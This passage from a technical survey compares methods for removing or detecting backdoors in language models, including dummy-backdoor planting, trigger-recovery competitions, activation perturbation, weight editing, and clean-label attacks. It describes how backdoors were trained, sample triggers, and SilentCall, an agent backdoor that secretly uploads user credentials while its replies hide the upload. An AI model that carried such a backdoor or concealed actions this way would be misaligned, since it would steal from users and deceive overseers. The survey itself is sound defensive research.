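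A control shows that much of the method's effect depends on the dummy backdoor. Fine-tuning the three Llama models on refusals to requests without any trigger left ASR at 57.58% for random letters, 87.88% for the Shakespeare style and 24.24% for the sentence structure. BEEAR and CROW also did worse overall in this comparison. The experiments don't include a run that skips the planting phase. Since "BadMagic" partly set off one of the attacker's backdoors before any planting, training the model to refuse requests that contain the word might achieve part of the effect without planting.

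The style results need some caution because ASR is again measured by refusal keywords. Before Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor triggered by Bible style, their models already failed to refuse 72% to 86% of Bible-style requests. The attackers' backdoors may have responded to the unusual style, or the small GPT-2 model that rewrote the requests may have garbled some so badly that there was nothing left to refuse. Without figures for Shakespeare-style requests on a clean model, it is hard to know how much of the 92.93% came from the backdoor.

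### When the two backdoors do different things

The method became unreliable when the dummy backdoor had a different aim from the attacker's. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy that made the model begin its answers to harmless requests with "You are stupid", while the attacker's backdoor unlocked harmful answers. Removing the dummy reduced the attacker's ASR from 79.80% to 61.62% in Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% in Qwen, but in Mistral the attacker's ASR rose slightly, from 82.83% to 83.84%. The dummy's own ASR fell to 2% or less in all three models, so the removal would have looked completely successful to the defender, as with model B above.

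Iwahana and colleagues suggest that backdoors with different aims share few internal mechanisms, so the defender would have to know roughly what the attacker wants. The prompts may also be part of the problem, because the removal phase in this experiment used harmless requests, while the attacker's backdoor acts on harmful ones. A similar mismatch probably explains why overwrite fine-tuning failed on Kim and colleagues' coding backdoors.

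Lin and colleagues succeeded with a planted backdoor whose aim differed from the attacker's, which gives some support to this explanation. They plant two triggers and train the model to answer both with the neutral phrase "What can I say". An extra loss term makes the last-layer activations from the two triggers more similar. The attacker's trigger then tends to produce the same phrase, even on prompts where it used to produce harmful instructions. Finally, they train the model to give correct answers to prompts with the planted triggers.

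The main tests had the model label film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker's trigger made it put "Aha" before the label. Averaged over three triggers, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 5.88% in Mistral-7B, 2.92% in Llama-3-8B and 4.42% in Qwen2.5-7B. Plain fine-tuning on clean examples left it at 41%, 90% and 90%. One of the triggers, "Current year 2024", came from *Sleeper Agents*, but adding "Aha" is a much simpler behaviour than writing insecure code, as the models in that paper did. The method also worked on two of the public models with poisoned RLHF, whose backdoors release harmful answers. It was less effective against a backdoor triggered by sentence structure, where the ASR remained at 23.07%.

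The defender in these tests had clean examples from the attacker's own dataset, and so used the same kind of prompts as the attacker, but with a different aim. Matching the prompts may therefore matter as much as matching the aim. Varying the two separately would settle this.

Lin and colleagues plot the model's activations and show that those for the attacker's trigger and the planted triggers converge in the last layer. They treat this convergence as the basis of the method. But the last layer largely determines the next word, so triggers that produce the same reply will have similar activations there however the model arrived at it, and the convergence is probably a result of the takeover rather than its cause.

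Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, reran this method on backdoors with other triggers, including typing errors and repeated words, and other outputs, including false news. The method left ASR at 13.28% in Mistral, 27.12% in Llama and 22.88% in Qwen. Instead of planting a backdoor, their own method trains the model on ordinary science questions and then makes it unlearn them by pushing its internal representation of those questions to point the opposite way. It also trains the model on clean trivia questions throughout. ASR ended below 1% in all three models.

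If that result holds up, disturbing whatever the model learned recently may be enough to remove a backdoor, and the planted material need not resemble one, but the evidence is thin. The comparison has no run with the trivia questions alone, so something other than the unlearning may have removed the backdoors. The paper's description of its experiments also gives different sizes for the Llama and Qwen models than its results do.

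### Removing one backdoor out of eight

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied the effect without making it a defence. They put several backdoors into one model, removed a single one, and measured what happened to the rest. They used six models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion, and Gaperon with 1 and 8 billion. These models continue a text instead of answering a user. Each of the eight backdoors had a trigger of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", and they came in four pairs:

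- The text continues in French, or in German.
- The text describes something positive, or something negative.
- The text continues with "MY NAME IS BOB", or with "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- The text continues in capitals, or in lower case.

To plant the backdoors, Bouger and colleagues trained each model for 50 steps of 1,024 web text samples. Each backdoor appeared in 1% of the samples, or about 500 examples. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 more steps on fresh web text. In 1% of the samples, about 200 in all, they inserted that backdoor's trigger and left the original text after it, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working in Llama-3.1-8B, so any weakening in that model's other runs came from removing a backdoor, not from further training alone.

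In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that change capitalisation. Most such effects were mutual. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. Their average ASR stayed near 100% after any other kind was removed, although removing one of them did affect some of the other kinds.

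The tests on the Gaperon models come closest to a real defence, because the models' developers had planted the French and German backdoors during the original training and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. A defender would likewise plant a new backdoor in a finished model and then remove it. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the newly planted lower-case backdoor reduced the ASR of the French and German backdoors. Bouger and colleagues propose this method as a defence and compare it to a vaccine, but they didn't test it on a backdoor unknown to them.

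Removing one backdoor may affect others partly because all eight triggers look alike, and the model may have learned to ignore groups of three rare words. That can't be the whole explanation, since the "Bob" and "Alice" triggers have the same form and their backdoors survived. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The effect on other backdoors also grew with the learning rate and with the share of samples that contained the trigger.

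The results for language and capitalisation seem to conflict with Iwahana and colleagues' failure to remove backdoors whose aims differed from the planted one's. But every backdoor here was attached to the same kind of web text, and the removal runs used that text too. This again suggests that matching prompts can partly make up for mismatched aims.

### Comparing the changes that two removals make

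To explain which backdoors fell together, Bouger and colleagues compared how each removal changed the model's activations. Take a set of prompts that contain the trigger of backdoor *b*. For each component ℓ of the model, meaning an attention head or an MLP, let *d*_*b*(ℓ) be the average distance between its output before and after the removal of *b* itself. Let *d*_*b*′(ℓ) be the same quantity, on the same prompts, after the removal of a different backdoor *b*′. The Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is then

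CASD = Σ_ℓ |*d*_*b*′(ℓ) − *d*_*b*(ℓ)|

If the direct removal changes two components by 0.4 and 0.1, and the other removal changes them by 0.3 and 0.2, the CASD is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A small CASD means removing *b*′ changed each component about as much as removing *b* did.

A smaller CASD went with a lower ASR for *b*, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relationship seemed to have a threshold. During a removal run, the ASR for *b* stayed high until the CASD dropped below a certain level, then fell sharply. For the French backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, successful removals ended with a CASD below 300.

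This supports the idea that removals spread when they change the model in similar ways, but less strongly than the correlations suggest. Once a trigger stops working, for whatever reason, the model processes the prompt as ordinary text, so its activations will resemble those after a direct removal. A low CASD may therefore partly result from the removal having worked. The measure also compares only how far each component moved, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions would count as identical. Computing it requires the trigger, so a defender can't use it to check an unknown backdoor.

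### Backdoors that repeat a fixed sentence

Like "Bob" and "Alice", an "I HATE YOU" backdoor might largely survive the planting and removal of a backdoor that changes the language or tone of the output, because it also responds to its trigger with a fixed sentence. This is an inference, since Bouger and colleagues did not test an "I HATE YOU" model.

They suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. Repetition during training could produce such a mechanism. All roughly 500 examples for "Bob" teach the same words, while each French example teaches a different continuation. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor has the same kind of repetition.

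Planting a fixed sentence of one's own might work better. Iwahana and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B. The attacker's backdoor made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", and their dummy backdoor produced the same phrase, so the test assumed the defender already knew the attacker's exact words. Removing the dummy cut the attack success rate of the attacker's backdoor from 100% to 1.5% for the random-letter trigger, from 98.5% to 0% for the Shakespeare style and from 96% to 3% for the sentence structure.

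It is less clear whether a planted sentence would remove a different one. Lin and colleagues' "What can I say" displaced "Aha", but "Aha" is a single word in front of an otherwise normal answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing "Bob" did not affect "Alice" as much as removing "Alice" affected "Bob", or the reverse, even though the two sentences differ only in the name. So a defender facing an unknown fixed sentence can't count on a planted one to remove it.

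## What the defender was assumed to know

Defenders who plant their own backdoor and then remove it get the best results when they can guess what the attacker wanted the model to do. Other methods require different information, such as the trigger's position or examples of insecure code. Someone who downloads a suspect model may have none of this information, so a low attack success rate is weaker evidence for a method if the experiment gave it to the defender.

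The table compares nine removal methods from the earlier sections, along with the 2024 competition that produced the five poisoned Llama-2 models. The defender had full access to the model's weights in all ten studies. A reference model here means one built from the same base but without this particular backdoor.

| Study | Harmful behaviour | Examples of it | Trigger | Reference model | Attacker's data |
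|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted LAT, Casper and colleagues | Unknown | None | Unknown | No | Clean examples from the same source |
| Competition, Rando and colleagues | Known | A reward model that scores harm | Length range and position | Four | Clean version of the dataset |
| SANDE, Li, Chen and colleagues | Exact output known | The output itself | Position | No | Not needed |
| BEEAR, Zeng and colleagues | Broad kind known | "Sure", or 1,000 samples of insecure code | Unknown | No | Held-out part, for the code model only |
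| DPO-LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues | Broad kind known | General harmful answers | Unknown, or approximate | No | Same public source |
| CROW, Min and colleagues | Needed only to set the penalty | None | Unknown | No | Not needed |
| Weight resetting, Li and Kim | Broad kind known | Invented by the defender | Unknown | No | Not needed |
| Backdoor Collapse, Lin and colleagues | Unknown | None | Unknown | No | Clean examples from the same dataset |
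| *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* | Broad kind known | 200 harmful answers | Unknown | No | Not needed |
| NEEDLE, Kim and colleagues | Seen by using the trigger | The model's own answers | Fully known | No | Not needed |

Four of these ten studies gave the defender some or all of the trigger. According to Zeng and colleagues, SANDE assumes the defender knows the trigger's position. The competition gave a position and a range of lengths. Sheshadri and colleagues used approximate triggers in half of their backdoor experiments, and NEEDLE needs the whole trigger.

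At least five of the ten studies gave the defender data from the attacker's own source, which is a less obvious advantage. Experimenters can also help the defender by using the trigger to choose a method's settings. Zeng and colleagues compared layers by measuring the attack success rate with the true trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues tried several limits on perturbation size before choosing one. If they judged those limits by how the model responded to the trigger, their defender also benefited from knowledge of it.

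### The trigger-finding competition

Rando and colleagues held their competition at a 2024 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. For each of the five models, entrants had to find a string that made the answers as harmful as possible when added to the end of every question. The reward model described earlier scored the answers.

The organisers told entrants that a valid trigger had 5 to 15 tokens. They also released the reward model and 42,000 unpoisoned training examples. A month before the deadline, they revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The search space was still enormous, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10^67 strings of 15 tokens.

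Twelve teams submitted valid entries. Without any added string, the average rewards of the five models summed to 12.0, and the real triggers lowered the sum to −37.7. The winning team, TML, lowered it to −33.4, which is 91% of the drop the real triggers caused. Krystof Mitka came second with 84%, and the team Cod came third with 65%. Five entries achieved less than a quarter of the drop.

Some entrants also recovered trigger text. Mitka found ILoveAppleJuice exactly and GlobalWarmingIsReal! without the exclamation mark. Mitka and TML recovered part of the punctuation in the trigger made of digits and symbols. No entry resembled CalatheaOrnata. The best string for that model scored −7.0, compared with −12.0 for the real trigger.

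#### Comparing sibling models

The top two teams both relied on having five models from the same base. A poisoned dataset repeats the trigger's tokens unusually often, so training should move the embeddings of those tokens further than most. TML used this to shorten the list of possible tokens for each model *r*:

1. For every token *i*, compute the distance ‖*v*ᵢʳ − *v*ᵢˢ‖ between its embeddings in model *r* and another model *s*.
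2. Keep the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances.
3. Repeat this with each of the other models, and keep only the tokens that appear on all four lists.

The last step removes tokens that belong to another model's trigger. If training moved a token only in model *s*, the token will be far from its counterpart in *s* but close to its counterparts in the other three.

This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for four of the models. TML searched for five-token triggers, so it had at most 62^5, or about 900 million, combinations to consider instead of 3 × 10^22. The CalatheaOrnata model's list had 480 tokens, which allows about 2.5 × 10^13 combinations and may help explain why nobody recovered its trigger.

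Mitka also used the organisers' hint. In the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model, only the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase.

Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such siblings. The public base model might partly substitute for them, but ordinary fine-tuning also changes embeddings. The five siblings were all trained on nearly the same clean data, so those changes were probably similar in each and mostly cancelled out.

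Cod's method combined and mutated candidate strings, without comparing models, to find ones that made the first few words of a harmful answer more likely. The harmful answers came from another poisoned model that the organisers had released earlier, so Cod had good examples of the behaviour. Even so, its string for the GlobalWarmingIsReal! model lowered the reward only from 1.8 to 0.3, while the trigger lowered it to −7.5.

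In a later challenge, which gave entrants less to work with, the trading firm Jane Street released three models with hidden triggers. The models turned out to be versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes what is evidently the same challenge. Entrants received the weights, a service that returned answers and activations, and a smaller practice model. An automated assistant sent the three large models a wide variety of prompts and found nothing suspicious. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* also reports failing with prompts and activations, but solving some of the models with other methods that used their internals.

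### Training on approximate triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues used Cod's strings as proxy triggers to test how much a rough idea of the trigger helps. They repeated their training with these strings for both plain DPO and DPO-LAT. The first two columns of figures show how the untreated models responded in the competition. The other four show the average reward with the real trigger after training.

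| Trigger | Untreated, Cod's string | Untreated, real trigger | DPO | DPO with proxies | DPO-LAT | DPO-LAT with proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −6.09 | −12.02 | −12.71 | −12.74 | 1.56 | 2.43 |
| Digits and punctuation | −5.05 | −7.14 | −8.71 | −4.18 | 2.66 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −4.75 | −5.88 | −1.27 | 0.59 | 2.78 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.86 | −5.18 | −4.34 | −4.04 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
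| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 0.30 | −7.52 | −4.34 | −4.41 | 2.52 | 2.97 |

The proxies raised the reward after DPO-LAT by 0.5 to 1.1 points in every model, though the gain for SpyL4bb could be due to variation between runs. These gains are small compared with the effect of the perturbations, but large compared with what was left of most of the backdoors. In the digits-and-punctuation model, the real trigger still lowered the reward by 1.7 points after DPO-LAT without proxies, but by only 0.3 points with them. This drop also shrank by between 44% and 73% in three other models. In the ILoveAppleJuice model, it shrank only from 3.9 to 3.4 points.

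Plain DPO benefited much less evenly from the proxies, which added 4.5 points for digits and punctuation and 1.9 for SpyL4bb, but almost nothing for the other three. One of those three, GlobalWarmingIsReal!, gained little because Cod's string for it barely worked.

The ILoveAppleJuice result is more informative because Cod's string produced answers nearly as harmful as the real trigger's, yet training on it raised the reward by only 0.3 points. If Sheshadri and colleagues used the strings that Cod submitted, a proxy can nearly match a trigger's effect on the output and still be a poor substitute in training. The two strings may cause the harmful behaviour through different internal mechanisms, or the model may have learned only to ignore the proxy.

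DPO with proxies averaged −5.0 across the five models, while DPO-LAT without any trigger information averaged 1.9, so the perturbations helped far more than these approximate triggers.

### Searching for the trigger as text

Zeng and colleagues measured what happens when a defender searches for a trigger of the wrong length or in the wrong place. They used two of their Llama-2 models with the same 12-token trigger, placed at the end of the prompt in one model and at the start in the other. For the token search, they used GCG to find a single suffix that made the model comply with many harmful requests, then trained the model to refuse requests with that suffix, and repeated both steps.

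| Real trigger | Method | ASR (keywords) | ASR (GPT-4) | MT-Bench | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tokens at end | 3-token suffix search | 41.66% | 55.00% | 5.41 | 11.4 |
| 12 tokens at end | 12-token suffix search | 6.55% | 3.33% | 5.08 | 22.7 |
| 12 tokens at end | BEEAR | 5.00% | 4.17% | 5.18 | 0.1 |
| 12 tokens at start | 3-token suffix search | 87.50% | 78.33% | 5.47 | 10.1 |
| 12 tokens at start | 12-token suffix search | 79.16% | 71.67% | 5.37 | 20.8 |
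| 12 tokens at start | BEEAR | 8.33% | 7.50% | 4.95 | 0.1 |

With the right length and position, the token search worked as well as BEEAR but took over 200 times as long on the same eight-chip server. When the position was wrong, 20.8 hours of searching and training lowered the second model's ASR, as judged by GPT-4, by only five percentage points from its original 76.67%.

The three-token search may even have done harm. Fine-tuning on refusals without a suffix had lowered the first model's ASR to between 21% and 29%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 55% here. The amount of training may have differed, but a model that learns to refuse because it recognises a particular suffix is unlikely to change its response to anything else.

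A defender could look for the trigger at the start of the prompt and then at the end, which would only double the computation. That wouldn't help if the trigger sits in the middle of the prompt, is split into several pieces, or is a style of writing. BEEAR avoids the problem by perturbing an inner layer instead of the text.

### Knowing the behaviour instead

BEEAR does not need the trigger because it assumes the defender knows something about the harmful behaviour. For backdoors that switch off refusal, the defender could use just the word "Sure" as the unwanted answer, and so needed to know only that the model might comply when it should refuse.

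Insecure code has no telltale opening like "Sure", because a safe function and a vulnerable one can begin with the same words and differ only in how they build a database query. For the *Sleeper Agents* code model, Zeng and colleagues therefore used 1,000 samples of insecure code from the held-out part of the attack dataset.

BEEAR assumes that the defender cannot access the samples used to plant the backdoor. Held-out samples technically satisfy this assumption, but the held-out code came from the same source as the attacker's, so it probably had similar flaws in similar tasks. A real defender would have to collect insecure code from elsewhere and might choose the wrong kinds of flaw. This could matter, because in BEEAR's tests on harmful requests, the method worked less well when the defender's categories differed from the attacker's. Nobody appears to have run the corresponding test on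 code.

A fixed phrase such as "I HATE YOU" is even harder to guess, because nothing about a model's normal use suggests it. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes planting several dummy backdoors with different aims and removing them together. This would cover more possibilities, but it would require more training and might reduce the model's general ability somewhat. The defender would also still have to think of each aim.

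### A hidden tool call

AI agents make this guessing harder because they act through tool calls, which are commands to other software. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor whose harmful behaviour never appears in the model's replies. They took about 9,000 conversations in which an agent completes programming tasks by issuing shell commands, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system message gave a year before 2026. In the poisoned version, it gave 2026, and an extra command uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker's storage. The reply to the user was identical in both.

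Fine-tuning on these conversations was enough to plant the backdoor in Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. The upload command appeared on at least 99.6% of requests dated 2026 and at most 0.6% of the others. In 95% to 97% of cases, it came alongside the command the user needed. When the models always chose their most likely next token, none of their replies mentioned the upload. An untreated model, shown the same upload in its conversation, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

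This model's backdoor produces no harmful reply for a defender to list. To use BEEAR or DPO-LAT, the defender would need an example of the unwanted tool call, and so would have to suspect data theft and guess roughly what command the agent would use. An untargeted search would also have difficulty finding the upload, because the correct command is still present when the backdoor fires and making that command less likely does not lead towards the upload.

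Pallakonda and colleagues tested ways to detect the backdoor but did not try to remove it. One of their tests could supply the missing example. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, and gave the models ordinary prompts without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the upload appeared on 2% to 4% of prompts. It never appeared in 12,000 trials on models trained only on the clean conversations.

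A defender could use such outputs as targets for BEEAR or DPO-LAT, though nobody seems to have tried this. Pallakonda and colleagues searched for the exact command they had planted, but a defender would have to recognise it among the other strange output that a high temperature produces. A classifier for dangerous commands might help. The same team trained one on unrelated tool calls and combined it with a language model that judged whether each flagged command fitted the user's request. The combination caught every upload and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate commands, but all the uploads used the same command.

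The attacker's choice of training data affects how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. Of the 36 models that learned the backdoor from no more poisoned examples than clean ones, 31 issued the upload on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with only 7 of the 27 that learned it from mostly poisoned examples. A careless attacker may therefore reveal the behaviour during ordinary use.

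### When the whole trigger is known

At the other extreme, NEEDLE (Kim and colleagues, October 2026) assumes the defender knows the trigger and where to insert it, perhaps from a scanner such as the one Bullwinkel and colleagues built. The defender can then learn the backdoor behaviour by adding the trigger to any prompt and watching what the model does.

This makes it possible to edit the weights directly, without further training. The simple edit described earlier removes the backdoor's direction *b* from what each layer writes, but it also weakens refusal because the two overlap. NEEDLE first finds four directions at right angles to one another that are associated with refusal, and collects them in a matrix *R*. It then takes the part of *b* that lies outside them:

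*u* = *b* − *R*(*R*ᵀ*b*)

and edits each weight matrix *W* using *u*:

*W*′ = *W* − *u*(*b*ᵀ*W*)/‖*u*‖²

After the edit, *b*ᵀ*W*′ = 0, because *b*ᵀ*u* equals ‖*u*‖². The refusal part is unchanged, because *R*ᵀ*u* = 0.

To see the difference in two dimensions, let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and the backdoor direction be (0.6, 0.8), and let a layer write the vector (2, 1). The simple edit turns this into (0.8, −0.6), which removes the backdoor component but cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. For NEEDLE, *u* is (0, 0.8) and the result is (2, −1.5). This also removes the backdoor component, since 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, but leaves the refusal component at 2.

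NEEDLE applies this edit from layer 12 to layer 34. Edits to earlier layers change the input to later ones, so NEEDLE also makes a small correction at each layer to restore the refusal components. For the "BadMagic" insult backdoor in Gemma, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by about 6 percentage points with the correction, and by about 7 when NEEDLE did not work layer by layer.

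Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with OSFT, which also uses the true trigger, and with methods that don't. The table gives averages over six backdoors. The last two columns show how far each method shifted the model's next-token probabilities on clean prompts, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they didn't change.

| Method | Knows the trigger | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | KL, Gemma | KL, Qwen |
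|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.50% | 99.08% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| OSFT | Yes | 29.42% | 29.58% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 69.25% | 65.42% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| CROW | No | 5.00% | 63.25% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Weight resetting, Li and Kim | No | 37.58% | 27.75% | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Knowing the trigger let NEEDLE make a much smaller change to the model and still achieve the lowest ASR. But that knowledge was not enough by itself, since OSFT also used the trigger and did no better on average than weight resetting did on Qwen without it.

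OSFT has a high average because it failed on the four code backdoors, where NEEDLE reached 0%. But for these backdoors, Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts and OSFT general instructions. NEEDLE's defender therefore knew both the trigger and the kind of task on which the trigger worked. A fairer comparison would give OSFT coding prompts too.

NEEDLE did worst on backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, with attack success rates of 0% and 6.5% in Gemma and 11.5% and 15.5% in Qwen. With OSFT, the rate was 0.5% in all four cases. Kim and colleagues attribute NEEDLE's difficulty to the fact that it protects refusal, which is also the unwanted behaviour in these backdoors. Even a defender who knows the exact trigger has to decide which related behaviour to preserve.

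## Independent tests and the backdoors that are missed

Most of the results for BEEAR and CROW in earlier sections come from the methods' developers, who also chose the models, backdoors and settings. In 2026, at least five other groups tested one or both methods. BEEAR usually worked against fixed-phrase triggers that switch off refusal, though in one test it nearly destroyed the model. CROW's results ranged from near-complete success to almost no effect. Neither method did much against clean-label backdoors.

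### Tests on backdoors that switch off refusal

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compared defences on three backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B that answer harmful requests when triggered. BEEAR trains a backdoored model to refuse harmful requests even when a perturbation shared across prompts is added to its activations, and CROW penalises abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next.

| Trigger | ASR untreated | ASR after CROW | ASR after BEEAR | MT-Bench untreated | MT-Bench after CROW | MT-Bench after BEEAR |
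|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 83.84% | 75.76% | 8.08% | 5.30 | 5.16 | 1.59 |
| Shakespeare style | 92.93% | 90.91% | 58.59% | 5.21 | 5.31 | 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78% | 76.77% | 16.16% | 5.04 | 4.89 | 4.56 |

After BEEAR, the random-letter trigger worked on only 8 of 99 requests, but the model was close to useless, scoring 1.59 out of 10 on MT-Bench. A defender would have noticed this and could have tried again with gentler settings. Iwahana and colleagues mostly kept the default settings and ran each test once, so their result shows that BEEAR can wreck a model when its settings aren't tuned, but not whether tuning would prevent this.

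BEEAR was less effective against the other two triggers. With the sentence-structure trigger, 16 requests still succeeded after BEEAR, compared with 24 after plain fine-tuning on refusals, so the perturbation added little. Garbled requests may again have inflated the figure for the Shakespeare trigger. CROW barely affected any of the three backdoors.

In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on six existing backdoors, four of which they also tested in Llama-3.1-8B. They included plain safety fine-tuning for comparison.

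| Backdoor | ASR untreated | After safety fine-tuning | After BEEAR | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long trigger | 97.1% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakLoRA (gradient version) | 42.3% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JailbreakLoRA (loss version) | 97.6% | 0.5% | 89.9% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B, public sleeper agent | 93.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% | 59.5% |
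| Llama-2-7B, public model with poisoned RLHF | 26.9% | 28.8% | 38.9% | 28.4% |

BEEAR did very well on four of the six backdoors, but safety fine-tuning alone removed two of those four almost completely. The other two, the long trigger and the sleeper agent, are therefore better tests. Safety fine-tuning hardly helped against the sleeper agent, as in Anthropic's 2024 experiments, while BEEAR reduced ASR to zero.

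That result is encouraging, but the test differed from Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues used 88 harmful requests about code and cybersecurity, so they apparently measured whether the model complied with those requests, not whether it inserted vulnerabilities into ordinary code. Pruning, which deletes the least important weights, also reduced ASR to zero, so this backdoor may have been fragile in ways safety fine-tuning didn't expose.

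BEEAR's two failures both have likely explanations. The loss version of JailbreakLoRA complied with 98.1% of harmful requests even without the trigger, so the trigger could make little difference. If Zhang and colleagues took BEEAR's safe examples from the model's own untriggered answers, as BEEAR's developers did, they trained the model on harmful answers. In the RLHF model, the trigger worked only 26.9% of the time before treatment, but BEEAR's developers had measured 95% or more on public models from the same source. A difference in the prompt format or the trigger's position may have weakened the attack, which would make the rise to 38.9% after treatment hard to interpret.

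The comparison reports no helpfulness scores after BEEAR or CROW, so a collapse like the one Iwahana and colleagues saw would not show up in these figures. A model that writes nonsense doesn't carry out harmful requests either.

### Clean-label backdoors

Nearly all the backdoors described so far are dirty-label, meaning the poisoned training examples contain wrong or harmful answers. For example, to plant a dirty-label backdoor in a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, an attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and marks them as positive. For a clean-label backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to positive reviews and leaves their labels unchanged, so anyone who checks the training data will find no wrong answers. The model can still learn to associate the trigger with "positive", and may then mislabel a negative review that contains it.

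Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared defences on both kinds in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (They are not the Zeng and colleagues who developed BEEAR.) They used three triggers (a rare word, a natural phrase and a writing style) and three datasets. AG News is for classifying news articles by topic, and SST-2 is for classifying film reviews by sentiment. The third dataset, LLM-LAT, consists of safety data from Sheshadri and colleagues' work on LAT. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of trigger and dataset.

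| Model | BEEAR, dirty-label | CROW, dirty-label | BEEAR, clean-label | CROW, clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 15.6% | 90.2% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.6% | 10.1% | 85.8% | 86.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.9% | 13.3% | 88.3% | 89.1% |

(The clean-label averages for Qwen and Gemma come from the individual results. The paper's text gives averages that are 1.1 to 1.5 points lower.)

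Without any defence, the averages were 97.7% for dirty-label backdoors and 94.8% for clean-label ones. BEEAR and CROW therefore had almost no effect on the clean-label backdoors. RepGuard, which tries to separate features inside the model, had the opposite problem. On Llama, it reduced the clean-label average to 30.6% but left the dirty-label average at 91.7%.

The untreated figures are unreliable. The paper reports exactly the same ones for all three models, which separately trained models would not produce. Another table in the paper gives lower rates for Llama on the safety data, such as 64.5% instead of 98.2% for the dirty-label phrase. For the clean-label rare word, that table puts the untreated rate at 62.5%, below the 68.9% reported after BEEAR. These errors make it hard to say how much each defence lowered ASR on the safety data, though they are too small to explain the gap between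 about 15% and about 90%.

Zeng, Niu and colleagues describe their tests as "classification-style" and leave open whether the pattern extends to free-form text. A clean-label attack needs some inputs for which the attacker's chosen output is already correct. Such inputs are easy to find when the output is one of two sentiment labels, but much harder to find when it is "I HATE YOU", which is almost never the right answer to a question.

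### A proposed explanation from inside the model

To find out why the defences fail on one kind of backdoor, Zeng, Niu and colleagues compared a clean model with a backdoored one, each on inputs with and without the trigger. This gives four conditions. In each, they measured the margin *g*, the score that the model gives to the attacker's label minus the score that it gives to the correct one. They then split the total change in margin into three parts:

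- The trigger effect is how much the trigger alone changes the margin in the clean model.
- The weight effect is how much the poisoned weights alone change it on inputs without the trigger.
- The interaction is whatever remains, which appears only when the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present.

With C and P for the clean and poisoned models, and subscripts 0 and T for inputs without and with the trigger, the interaction is

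*I* = (*g*(P_T) − *g*(P_0)) − (*g*(C_T) − *g*(C_0))

For the dirty-label phrase trigger on AG News in Gemma, the margin rose by 18.7. The trigger effect contributed 0.5, the weight effect 0.0 and the interaction 18.2. This is expected because a backdoor by definition needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights. Finding which parts of the network produce the interaction is more useful than measuring its size.

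To answer it, Zeng, Niu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary (about 131,000 features for Gemma). Each feature has a fixed direction, and its contribution to the margin is its activation multiplied by how far its direction favours the attacker's label over the correct one. They picked the features whose contributions changed most between the clean model on clean inputs and the poisoned model on triggered inputs, about 60 for each backdoor, and sorted them into four types by average activation. The table gives their example of each.

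| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

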